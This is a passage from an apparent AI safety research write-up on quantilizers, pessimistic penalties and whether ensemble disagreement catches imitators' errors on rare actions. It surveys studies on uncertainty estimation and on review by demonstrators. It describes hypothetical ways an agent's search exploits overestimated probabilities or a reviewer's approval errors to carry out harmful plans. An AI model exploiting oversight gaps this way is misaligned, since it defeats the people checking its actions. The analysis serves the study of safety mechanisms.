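Pessimism gains even more when there are several situations to learn about. With S situations, where C* now describes the worst-covered one, its regret is about

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 situations and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 for expert data and 0.11 for C* = 2. No method can do much better at any level of C*, and the pessimistic rule doesn't need to know C* in advance.

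With only one situation, however, the right penalty strength does depend on C*. Without a penalty, the rule picks the action with the best average. As the penalty grows, the rule comes closer to picking the most common action. The regret from picking the most common action shrinks exponentially with N if the best action makes up more than half of the data, but this strategy can fail completely if the best action is in the minority. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single strength is optimal in both cases.

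This is a problem for quantilizers, which are useful mainly when people rarely take the best available action, as with G, which has a C* of 100. With 10,000 examples, √(C*/N) is 0.1 for G, compared with about 0.01 for nearly expert data. Strong pessimism loses the least utility when the demonstrator is already close to the best, but an agent then gains little by searching for something better.

A correct prior weakens the case for pessimism about rewards. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared a greedy rule with a pessimistic one on simulated problems drawn from the same prior the learner used. The greedy rule did better on average, as the paper's theory predicted. This agrees with Smith and Winkler's result that, when the prior is right, the chosen option's true value doesn't fall short of its posterior mean on average.

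Optimism about an imitator's probabilities is still unreasonable. Regret in a bandit problem counts missed opportunities and bad choices alike, as lost reward, but a quantilizer's errors are less symmetric. Underestimating G's probability loses at most the 3 units of utility by which G beats ordinary actions, while overestimating X's can lead to a harm of 1000 that the utility function doesn't record. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding how strong the penalty should be than for deciding whether to have one. An operator can start from the harm limit and the largest overestimate that seems plausible, then use the weakest penalty that keeps expected harm within the limit. If the agent still abstains too often, more demonstrations of good but unusual actions would help more than weakening the penalty, because they reduce disagreement about the actions worth keeping.

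## Does disagreement reveal errors on rare and unfamiliar actions?

Every penalty described so far relies on imitators disagreeing more about an action when their estimates of its probability are worse. Experiments support this mainly for familiar data, where disagreement tends to be higher on harder cases. In unfamiliar situations, separately trained models often agree even when they are all wrong, and one study found that disagreement fell as errors rose.

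### Density models and unfamiliar images

The models most similar to an imitator are density models, which learn how probable different pieces of data are. Researchers often test them by training on one set of images and checking whether images from another set get lower scores. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores lower than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect detection, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means unfamiliar images usually score higher than familiar ones.

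Choi and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. A single model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.075, meaning that it nearly always rated the house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 images. The WAIC score, which penalizes disagreement among five models, had an AUROC of 1.00. Choi and colleagues found this puzzling, because WAIC had the same weakness as plain likelihood in a toy example with normal distributions. They suspected that the house numbers were so unlike the training images that their scores depended heavily on how each model's training began.

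*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) later reported a failed attempt to replicate this result, also with five Glow models. Images of house numbers had WAIC scores that overlapped with those of the familiar images or were higher. Two known differences in the training procedure didn't explain the discrepancy.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated the test with flow matching, a newer way to train image models. They trained five models on each of three image sets. The table shows the AUROC for each combination.

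| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood of one model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.450 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.449 |

WAIC did better than likelihood in the two cases where likelihood usually ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones, and worse in the other four. Five of the six results moved toward 0.5, the chance level, much as they would if the penalty were random noise. Bomatter and colleagues found that, for the models trained on CIFAR-10, the variance values for familiar images and for house numbers largely overlapped.

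Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, judge a detection score by the gap between its averages on familiar and unfamiliar data. By this standard, subtracting the variance helps only if the variance is larger on average on the unfamiliar data, which the method does not ensure.

Bomatter and colleagues suggest that flow-matching models give much more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. If so, better training methods may remove the disagreement that WAIC relies on but leave the errors in place. The change of model can't be the whole explanation, though, because the failed replication in 2019 also used Glow.

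These tests measure whether a score can detect unfamiliar images, which isn't quite the same as detecting overestimates. A very plain image can have a high density under the true distribution even though images like it almost never occur, because so few such images are possible. Still, if the variance doesn't rise on images this different from the training data, we have little reason to expect it to rise on an unfamiliar action.

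### Why separately trained models agree

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement reflects how training works rather than what the models don't know. In a version of Young's example adapted to imitation, two equally common types of demonstrator behave identically in ordinary situations. In one unusual situation, the first type takes a certain action 90% of the time and the second takes it 10% of the time. An imitator has learned from many demonstrators of both types and now has to predict one it has seen only in ordinary situations.

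The best prediction is 50%, and every well-trained imitator will make it, so their disagreement is zero. But the true probability is either 90% or 10%, depending on the person's type, and knowing the type would reduce the uncertainty about the action by 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats throughout.

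An ensemble would measure the uncertainty correctly if each member's predictions matched one type of demonstrator, giving either 90% or 10%. Ordinary training removes this variety because averaging over the types gives a better average score. The three imitators in the earlier example are useful only because they don't average in this way. If they did, each would give the harmful action X the average of their current estimates. Taking the minimum would then change nothing, and the agent would take X about a third of the time, as it does with no penalty.

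Young's theorem assumes that the best prediction is unique, that the networks can represent it, and that training gets arbitrarily close to it. Real training stops short of this, so some disagreement remains. The assumptions best fit models that train on many related tasks and infer the current one from context. An imitator built from a large language model might work like this, since it could infer a person's habits from a few examples in its prompt.

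More demonstrations help in this example only if they include the unusual situation. If one demonstration in a million includes it, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 780,000 demonstrations. Ten observations of the person in the unusual situation would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.01 nats.

Young also analyzes the opposite case, in which the data leave many solutions open and training picks one of them. Here the model is linear, with more weights than training examples, and fits every example exactly. Each ensemble member starts from random weights with standard deviation α. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the examples determine and leaves the rest of the starting values as they were. For a new input x, the variance of the members' predictions is

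α² · ‖x⊥‖²

where x⊥ is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can produce. A Bayesian whose prior for the weights has standard deviation τ would have a variance of τ² · ‖x⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which depends on a training setting that has nothing to do with the demonstrator. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

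This second result is less damaging to penalties than Young's conclusion suggests. The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian. Changing the penalty's strength could correct the scale if someone knew the right factor, but it can't help when the members have converged on the same hedged prediction.

Jain and Bates (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Using two sets of everyday photographs, one set of skin-lesion images, and one set of news articles, they trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of each dataset. This let them separate variation due to the choice of data from variation due to the randomness of training. Variation from the data was only 11% to 66% as large as variation from training. An ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on the same data,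 captured the variation from training well, with a rank correlation between 0.94 and 0.97.

Jain and Bates also prove that, as data grows, the total of the two parts approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. So an ordinary ensemble may capture most of what a Bayesian would report. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right and that the data can identify it. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. Young's example violates the second, because no amount of ordinary data can identify the person's type.

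The two papers are therefore compatible. Training randomness can account for most of the uncertainty on typical test examples and still reveal nothing about a question that the data leave open. The data are more likely to leave open the probability of a rare action in an unfamiliar situation. Jain and Bates's reweighting also kept every example in every copy of the data, so it may understate how much an estimate depends on a rare action that appeared only once.

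Both papers measure disagreement across all possible outcomes, using the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Rare actions hardly affect this number. The three imitators' estimates for X differ by a factor of 10,000, but their disagreement about whether the demonstrator will do X is only 0.0035 nats. Two imitators that give an optional comma probabilities of 45% and 55% disagree by 0.0050 nats, so an agent that asked for help whenever this measure was high would ask more readily about the comma than about X. The penalty rules avoid this particular problem because they compare the estimates for one action at a time.

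### When the architecture enforces agreement

Members can also agree because their design favors the same kind of answer. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks on eight datasets of graphs, such as road networks and molecules. These models make predictions by repeatedly passing information between neighboring points in a graph.

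In well-known image experiments, an ensemble assigns the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single model does. In the graph classification tasks that Vieira and colleagues examined most closely, the gain was below 1%. On data chosen to differ from the training set, the gain stayed below 3%. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern as ensembles of five.

The failure was clearest in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes highest where it had training data. On average, its speed estimates were closer to the truth than those of a baseline that made the same prediction for every road. But because the ensemble was overconfident, its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 2.39 compared with the baseline's 1.37 (lower is better).

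The members had not simply converged on the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, which suggests that different weights were producing nearly the same predictions. Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound. If every member fits the training data exactly, the total variance V of their predictions satisfies

V ≤ (R − R_min)/λ

R is the average roughness of a member's predictions, meaning how much they change between neighboring nodes. R_min is the least roughness that still fits the training data. λ measures how well the training nodes connect to the rest of the network. The members agree at the training nodes because they fit the same data. If their predictions also have to change gradually, they can't diverge much elsewhere.

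This bound applies to predictions about individual nodes, so it doesn't directly apply to language models or other imitators. Disagreement also makes up a much larger share of the uncertainty in some image tasks. But the result shows that unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce disagreement. The members also have to generalize in different ways, and models with the same architecture may not.

### A robot on a slippery floor

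Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three models to predict what would happen after each movement and compared the models' disagreement with the actual error in the predicted position of the block.

Under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to error when the models predicted one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation was still 0.41 after accounting for how far the block moved, so movement explained only part of it. But an agent that plans ahead has to feed the models' predictions back into them, and by the fifteenth step the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

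Disagreement indicated error much less reliably when conditions changed. On a slippery floor, one-step prediction error was 2.79 times as large as before, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its earlier level. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement by 13%. When the robot made movements unlike those in its training data, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. This last test is the closest to a search among unfamiliar actions, and in it disagreement rose with the error, but by far too little.

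Khan and Šiljak traced the failure on the slippery floor to the models using the contents of their video frames but ignoring the block's motion between them. Each model received three frames, which together show how the block is moving. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, prediction errors changed by only a few percent, even on the slippery floor. Because the models ignored motion, they could not detect that the block was sliding, and the sliding would not make their predictions disagree.

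All the training data came from a world with one friction setting, in which the block moved only while the robot was touching it. A model could do well there without learning to track the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble wouldn't fix this, because every member would still ignore the relevant information. Imitators could fail in the same way. If every demonstration of a bank transfer had a manager's approval, the imitators could match the demonstrations without learning that approval matters. They might all predict the transfer just as confidently when the approval was missing.

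The experiment covers one task and three models, which were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied. Better-trained models would change the alarm rates. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining doesn't explain the main finding.

Khan and Šiljak also cite Vakalis's audit of five similar models, which measured how strongly disagreement correlated with errors in the models' internal description of the scene. The correlation was 0.678 when a policy for the task chose the actions. With random actions it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

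### When more members make disagreement less useful

Adding members measures disagreement more precisely, but *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) shows that it can also make the measurement less useful. The paper considers people who can check only a fraction of a classifier's decisions and want to start with the ones most likely to be wrong. In its model, each member's score is the sum of the correct signal, an error that all members share, and the member's own error, which is larger on unfamiliar cases.

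With many members, the error left in the average is mostly shared, and disagreement can't reveal it. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the extra information about errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of members. In one of their main settings, members' own errors are three times as large on unfamiliar cases. Knowing that a case is unfamiliar then changes the chance of an error by at most 22 percentage points with three members and 2.2 points with 30.

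They also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members. Checking the 10% of cases with the most disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than checking the cases where the average prediction was least certain. Combining the average prediction with disagreement found at most 3.7 percentage points more of the errors than using the average prediction's uncertainty alone.

The study includes no trained models and concerns errors in an average. Taking the minimum of several imitators' estimates doesn't average their errors, so adding imitators can still help. But for rules that subtract disagreement from an average, making the penalty more precise doesn't necessarily make it more informative.

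### Imitators with too little variance

An imitator can also underestimate how random the demonstrator's actions are. For continuous actions such as steering, imitators often predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes how this variance can collapse toward zero in states unlike those in the demonstrations, where the imitator has the least reason to be confident.

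The paper tested the consequences with an imitator whose mean predictions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. It kept those predictions fixed, reduced the imitator's variance from 0.01 to 0.001, and trained an agent under a penalty for diverging from the imitator. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the adjustments it caused became extremely large, training became unstable, and the agent performed worse.

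If the imitator's variance collapses, the density a quantilizer relies on is too high near the mean action and too low farther away. Suppose the correct variance is 0.01 and the imitator predicts 0.001. The density at the mean is then about 3.2 times too high in each dimension, or about 3,200 times too high for a robot arm with seven independent joints. At a distance of 0.3 from the mean in one dimension, the density falls from 1/90 of its peak value to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of it, which rules out reasonable alternatives.

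How much an ensemble can help with this depends on where its members' predictions collapse. If they all collapse around nearly the same mean, the members agree on an action and greatly overestimate its probability. If they collapse around different means, each member assigns almost no probability to the others' most likely actions. The minimum probability across members is then close to zero for every action, so the agent abstains.

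### Selecting for uncertainty that looks too small

Even if disagreement predicts error well on average, it may be less reliable for the actions an agent selects, because those actions are not a typical sample. The agent tends to select actions with inflated estimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty also makes the agent favor actions whose measured uncertainty is too small.

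Suppose V and W are harmful actions, each with utility 10, harm 1000 and a true probability of 10⁻⁶. Three imitators overestimate both probabilities equally on average, but happen to disagree much more about V. The agent subtracts one standard deviation from the mean estimate and uses q = 0.01.

| Action | Three estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic probability | Share of selection |
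|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.0100, 0.0019, 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0043 | 0 | 0% |
| W | 0.0050, 0.0040, 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 | 32% |

Without the penalty, V and W would each fill 40% of the selection, and the expected harm would be 800. The penalty lowers this to 318, still far above the limit of 0.2 for these two actions. With the penalty, the agent takes W but never V, so all the remaining harm comes from W, whose mean estimate is nearly five standard deviations too high. The error for V is slightly less than one standard deviation, so someone who checked the ensemble on actions like V would conclude that its uncertainty was about right.

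A few imitators can agree like this by chance. If their errors are independent and normal, the standard deviation across three imitators will be less than a fifth of the true value about 6% of the time, and across five about 0.5% of the time. A search over many actions will find such cases, and the penalty will not exclude them.

Selection weakens the penalty's protection in the earlier model of five imitators, where the errors in log-probability had a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. For a rare action chosen in advance, the variance of the five log-probabilities averages 1.6, so the WAIC penalty typically divides the estimate by about 5. Among the actions that survive the penalty, the variance averages only 0.89, and the estimate has typically been divided by 2.4. With 50 imitators, selection would lower the average variance only from 1.96 to 1.81, so adding imitators solves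 most of this problem when the agreement is due to chance.

Uncertainty penalties don't solve this problem when the imitators share more error on some actions than on others. Suppose that five imitators' errors are independent for half of the rare actions and have a correlation of 0.9 for the other half, and that a single imitator would propose both halves equally often. If the agent uses the geometric mean, actions from the highly correlated half make up 81% of the rare actions that remain. With the WAIC penalty, they make up 95%, although the penalty still reduces the total probability of rare actions.

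Statisticians can correct for selection when they know how uncertain each estimate is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) constructs a confidence region that covers all the candidates at once, so it remains valid for whichever one is selected. The simplest version of this idea uses a wider margin when there are more candidates. For normal errors, a lower bound that holds 95% of the time requires a margin of 1.6 standard deviations for one action and 3.9 for 1,000 actions at once. But W would still pass with the wider margin, because its standard deviation is too small.

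Direct measurements of this effect are scarce. The closest is a study by Berger and colleagues, described by Khan and Šiljak, of models that predict many steps ahead for a planning agent. The predictions drifted toward situations that were common in the training data, where the models disagreed less, even as their errors grew. Where those situations also had high rewards, the models overestimated how well the plan would do. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own 50-step predictions, in which disagreement kept rising. However, the robot's movements in that test followed a fixed script, so no search was favoring plans with low disagreement.

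## Can the uncertainty estimate itself be checked?

We can check an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with what the demonstrator does. This works for common actions, but checking the estimate for an action that people take once in a million decisions usually requires more data than anyone could collect. Asking the demonstrator about the actions an agent has selected requires much less data, but it measures something slightly different.

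### What counting can show

Suppose the demonstrator has faced the same decision n times. If an action never appeared, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because an action with probability 3/n would fail to appear only about 5% of the time. The lower bound is zero, since the demonstrator might never take the action. If the action appeared once, the 95% lower bound is about 0.05/n, because a rarer action would have less than a 5% chance of appearing.

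An agent that relied only on counting would therefore never take an action it hadn't seen. Any positive ℓ(a) for an unseen action depends on how the imitator generalizes from other situations, and counting can't confirm that it does so correctly. Counting can rule out large probabilities, but slowly. It takes about three million decisions without an action to show that the action's probability is below 10⁻⁶.

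Selection can also invalidate the bound for an action seen once. In the earlier example with 10,000 different actions, each as rare as X, a batch of 100 demonstrations contains one of them on average. Its lower bound would be 0.0005, which is 500 times its true probability. The 95% confidence applies to an action chosen before looking at the data, but this one was chosen because it appeared there. A bound that covers all 10,000 actions at once would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the true probability. However, the useful action G would get the same low bound if it appeared once.

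### Two answers to the same question

With only one answer per situation, we can't tell whether an imitator is uncertain because the demonstrator acts randomly or because the imitator lacks information. If people take an action half the time in situations that look alike to the imitator, each person might be choosing at random, or half of them might always take it and the other half never. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) showed in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a second answer helps distinguish these cases. Their method trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same prompt and gives it one answer as input when it predicts the other. If the model already has the right probabilities for the demonstrator, the extra answer won't improve its prediction, so a change in the prediction shows that the model was missing something about the demonstrator.

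This would work even in Young's example, where every ensemble member predicts 50% for a person whose true probability of taking the action is either 90% or 10%. A model trained on pairs of answers from the same person would also start at 50%, but after seeing the person do so once, it would predict 82%.

Let p̂(a,a) be the model's probability that both answers are a. Assume that the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that its predictions match the averages over the situations it treats alike. Within any one situation the answers are independent, so the probability that both are a is p(a)². This gives

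p̂(a) = the average of p(a)

p̂(a,a) = the average of p(a)²

V(a) = p̂(a,a) − p̂(a)² = the variance of p(a)

In Young's example, V is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so the true probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 around the prediction of 0.5.

Cantelli's inequality turns the variance into a lower bound. It states that a quantity with variance V falls at least λ below its mean with probability at most V/(V + λ²). Setting this probability to β and solving for λ gives

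ℓ(a) = p̂(a) − √(V(a) · (1/β − 1))

or zero if the result is negative. With β = 0.05, the agent subtracts 4.36 standard deviations. This is the earlier lower confidence bound, except that k now follows from the chosen failure rate and the standard deviation includes ignorance that all the members of an ensemble might share.

For example, suppose p̂(a) = 0.01. The table shows how the bound depends on the model's prediction after it has seen the demonstrator take the action once.

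| Predicted probability after seeing a | Standard deviation of p(a) | ℓ(a) with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0056 |
| 0.0105 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0 |

The bound reaches zero when seeing the action raises its predicted probability by more than about 5%. The bound is this strict because Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean and variance, so it must hold for even the worst distribution that fits them.

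Johnson and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for an action that an agent selects, provided the selection depends on the situation only through the model's predictions. An agent with a utility function will often violate this condition. Suppose the imitator ignores whether a manager has approved a bank transfer, and the utility function favors unapproved transfers because they are faster. The agent then selects transfers mainly when people would avoid them, so the imitator's average over approved and unapproved transfers no longer applies.

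Even when the condition holds, β = 0.05 allows ℓ(a) to be too high, by any factor, for one selected action in 20. Lowering β to one in a million would require a margin of 1,000 standard deviations.

The method also depends on who gives the answers. If two random members of a group answer each prompt, the model treats differences between members as part of the group's randomness, whereas if one person answers twice, those differences count as something the model could learn. But a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it, and the method would then overestimate how much the model has left to learn.

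The method needs a second real answer for each input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends it to predicting continuous quantities, which would include actions such as steering. The paper shows that a model trained with only one real answer per input can estimate the total uncertainty but can't separate the part due to gaps in what it has learned from the part due to randomness in the data.

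### Tests on images, statements and paths

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare the model's estimate of its squared error with the actual error. They also made a harder version by scrambling the center of each image and dividing each label into three.

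| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network designed to notice unfamiliar inputs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed the same when its actual error nearly tripled, while the estimates from pairs rose with the error. This is good evidence that using pairs can detect errors that an ensemble misses. But these totals mostly reflect labels that many people choose, so they are weak evidence about very rare answers.

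In another test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Johnson and colleagues measured its confidence in a statement as p̂(a) divided by the probability it gave the statement after the same statement had appeared once. In theory, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus this confidence, and the results mostly agreed. The model's confidence was 0.25 for the statement that a digit it hadn't learned was six, and about 1 for the correct statement about a digit it had learned was eight.

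But the method sometimes failed on rare statements. The model assigned a probability of about 1 in 7,800 to the claim that "eight" is spelled with eight letters. After seeing this claim once, it assigned a far lower probability to a repetition, so its confidence was about 15,000, although a calibrated model's confidence can't exceed 1. The variance estimate for such a statement is negative, so a simple penalty would not lower its probability. Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting any statement whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. That would catch this error, but only because the error produced an impossible number.

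The test closest to an imitator choosing actions involved paths across a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model was shown it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained it on pairs of expert paths that avoided the same patch, then rejected every path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. This left only paths around the lake when the patch was hidden. The model still crossed the ice when the patch was visible, although the filter occasionally rejected a safe path.

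In one version, the agent generated 6,400 paths and searched them for the most probable one that passed the filter, rather than the one with the highest utility. The lake also had only nine possible unsafe patches, so the training data covered each of them many times.

### What happens at one in a million

If an action has probability 0.01 in every situation, both answers in a pair will choose it about once in 10,000 pairs. To measure that rate with a standard error of 5% of the rate, we would need about 400 matches, or four million pairs. The earlier table shows that a 5% increase can determine whether we keep or remove an action.

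An action with probability 10⁻⁶ produces a match about once in 10¹² pairs. Matches would be more common if a few people took the action often, so finding none is some evidence against that. But a million pairs without a match only show that the standard deviation of p(a) is below about 0.0017, a limit 1,700 times the probability. The model's value for p̂(a,a) is therefore another extrapolation, no easier to check than the original estimate.

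The method also assumes that the model is calibrated, which can be false in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.01 whether or not it has just been shown X. The estimated variance is zero, so ℓ(X) is 0.01 even if the true probability is 10⁻⁶. In a test with one input variable, Johnson and colleagues found that their model was overconfident outside the range of its training data. They suggest adding a method that detects unfamiliar inputs.

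### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to k answers per prompt. The demonstrator's probability p(a) of giving answer a may vary across situations that a model treats alike. A model is higher-order calibrated if it correctly predicts the whole distribution of these probabilities, not just their average. Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate the mean and variance of p(a), and k answers are enough to estimate its first k moments, which are the averages of p(a), p(a)² and so on up to p(a)^k.

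Knowing higher moments can make the margin much smaller. To cover all but one case in a million, a bound based on the variance alone needs 1,000 standard deviations. If the fourth moment is also known and matches that of a normal distribution, about 42 are enough. Ahdritz and colleagues derive intervals of this kind, with an additional allowance for calibration error.

Their method can also correct an existing model without retraining it. They group the prompts that the model treats alike, collect k answers to each prompt in a sample, and use the observed mixture of answers as the prediction for the group. In a test on CIFAR-10H, estimates of how much people inherently disagreed about an image improved as k increased, well beyond two answers. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people found easy to recognize, which suggests the method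 was finding gaps in the model's knowledge.

The data needed grows quickly with the required precision. For a yes-or-no action and two answers per prompt, the theorem from Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 100,000 prompts per group to get within 0.01 of the true mixture with 95% confidence. Getting within 10⁻⁶ would take about 10¹³ prompts. With more possible actions, the requirement can grow as the number of actions raised to the power k, where k is the number of answers per prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some tasks don't allow repeated answers. The method is more practical when the demonstrator is itself a model that can answer the same prompt many times.

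### Coverage for typical cases and for selected ones

Conformal methods offer guarantees without assuming that a model is right. In the basic version, researchers measure a model's errors on a held-out calibration set and find a threshold that, say, 95% of them fall below. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, there is at least about a 95% chance that its error will fall below the threshold.

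This guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. If rare actions make up 1% of the set, the threshold could be wrong for all of them and still hold for 99% of cases. An agent that selects mainly rare actions could then have no protection. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for a group that makes up one case in a million would require an overall failure rate below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires a calibration set of at least 20 million cases.

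A further problem is that the true probability p(a) never appears in the data, so researchers can't measure the error in p̂(a) directly. Johnson and colleagues solve this with pairs. For the yes-or-no question of whether the demonstrator takes action a, let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. In any given situation,

the average of (y₁ − p̂(a)) · (y₂ − p̂(a)) = (p(a) − p̂(a))²

The uncertainty estimate can be tested on held-out pairs. If the squared error on these pairs averages three times the predicted variance, multiplying every variance by three corrects the overall level. The theorem accounts for the limited number of pairs and requires no assumption about the demonstrator or the quality of the model.

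The method sets a minimum on the variance for stability, which is 0.02² in Johnson and colleagues' demonstration with a million pairs. Even if the variances need no correction, a 95% interval with this minimum extends at least 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so the lower bound is zero for every action with an estimated probability below 9%. The guarantee is for randomly drawn situations and may fail for those in which an agent selects a particular action. Johnson and colleagues suggest defining the important groups in advance and correcting each separately, but that requires enough data from every group.

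In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) applied a conformal method to simulated robots that learn from recorded behavior. The method compares an ensemble's disagreement about future reward with a threshold from held-out errors, and makes learning more cautious where disagreement is relatively high. It averaged 85.2 over nine tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. In a single-run test of one task, removing the conformal step lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. The full method averaged 101.6 on that task in the main results, so single runs vary a lot. Upadhyay describes the conformal step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state.

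Another kind of check needs only one answer per situation. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if its average prediction is right for each level and pattern of uncertainty it reports. Suppose an ensemble gives a mean probability of 1% to many actions, and its members disagree widely about some of them and little about others. If the ensemble is calibrated in this sense, people will take the actions in each group about 1% of the time. If they take the disputed ones much less often, the agent needs a penalty for disagreement. Passing this check doesn't show that the reported spread is correct, because it tests only the mean within each group.

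### Asking the demonstrator about selected actions

An ordinary test set will probably not contain X, but an agent that overestimates X may select it constantly. Showing the agent's selections to the demonstrator therefore tests the estimates that matter most. In the earlier example where the agent uses the plain mean of three imitators, X makes up 33.7% of its selections, so there is about a 98% chance that ten random selections would include X at least once. The agent should also ask the demonstrator about actions on which the imitators agree, because an agent that asks only about disagreements, like Filos and colleagues' driving planner, would miss errors the imitators share.

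The demonstrator has to review more selections as the agent gets safer. In the same example, the harm limit allows X to make up at most 0.01% of selections. To confirm this with 95% confidence by sampling, the demonstrator would have to review about 30,000 selections and find no instance of X. If the agent instead asks the demonstrator before every action, no sample is needed, but this takes up the demonstrator's time for as long as the agent operates and may be too slow for tasks such as driving.

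The forum post *Reliable prediction* describes a learning framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows") that makes this trade-off explicit. For each question, the learner either gives a prediction within ε of a good one or declines and receives the answer. For rare actions, ε has to be very small, because a learner allowed an error of 0.01 could give X a probability of 0.01 when the right value is 10⁻⁶.

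A firm no from the demonstrator is good evidence that they would rarely take the action, so the agent can set ℓ(a) to zero. But a yes doesn't justify raising ℓ(a), because it shows only that the action seems acceptable. People approve of many plans they would never have come up with, and a plan that the demonstrator would choose with probability 10⁻⁶ may still look reasonable to them.

This matters because a quantilizer relies on people's habits to limit harms that nobody has noticed. People may avoid an action without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and may see no objection to it if asked directly. Approval mainly screens out harms that the reviewer can recognize.

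A search can also exploit a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, with independent errors. An agent that submits 100 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, which it can then carry out. Limiting how often the agent can resubmit reduces this risk.

We could test the probability itself by letting the demonstrator act without seeing the agent's choice. If the agent selects actions with an estimated probability of 1%, the demonstrator should make the same choice about 1% of the time. No matches in 300 decisions would be strong evidence that the estimates are too high on average, since this would happen only about 5% of the time if they were correct. This check includes the effect of selection, and it can reveal a 10,000-fold overestimate of X without requiring us to measure a probability of 10⁻⁶.

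The check is still an average, so frequent matches on harmless actions could hide overestimates of harmful ones. Low estimates also take many decisions to test this way, about 30,000 for an estimate of 10⁻⁴. For long plans and messages, exact matches would almost never occur, so reviewers would have to compare broader categories, such as whether a message asks for money. But two messages in the same category can do very different amounts of harm.
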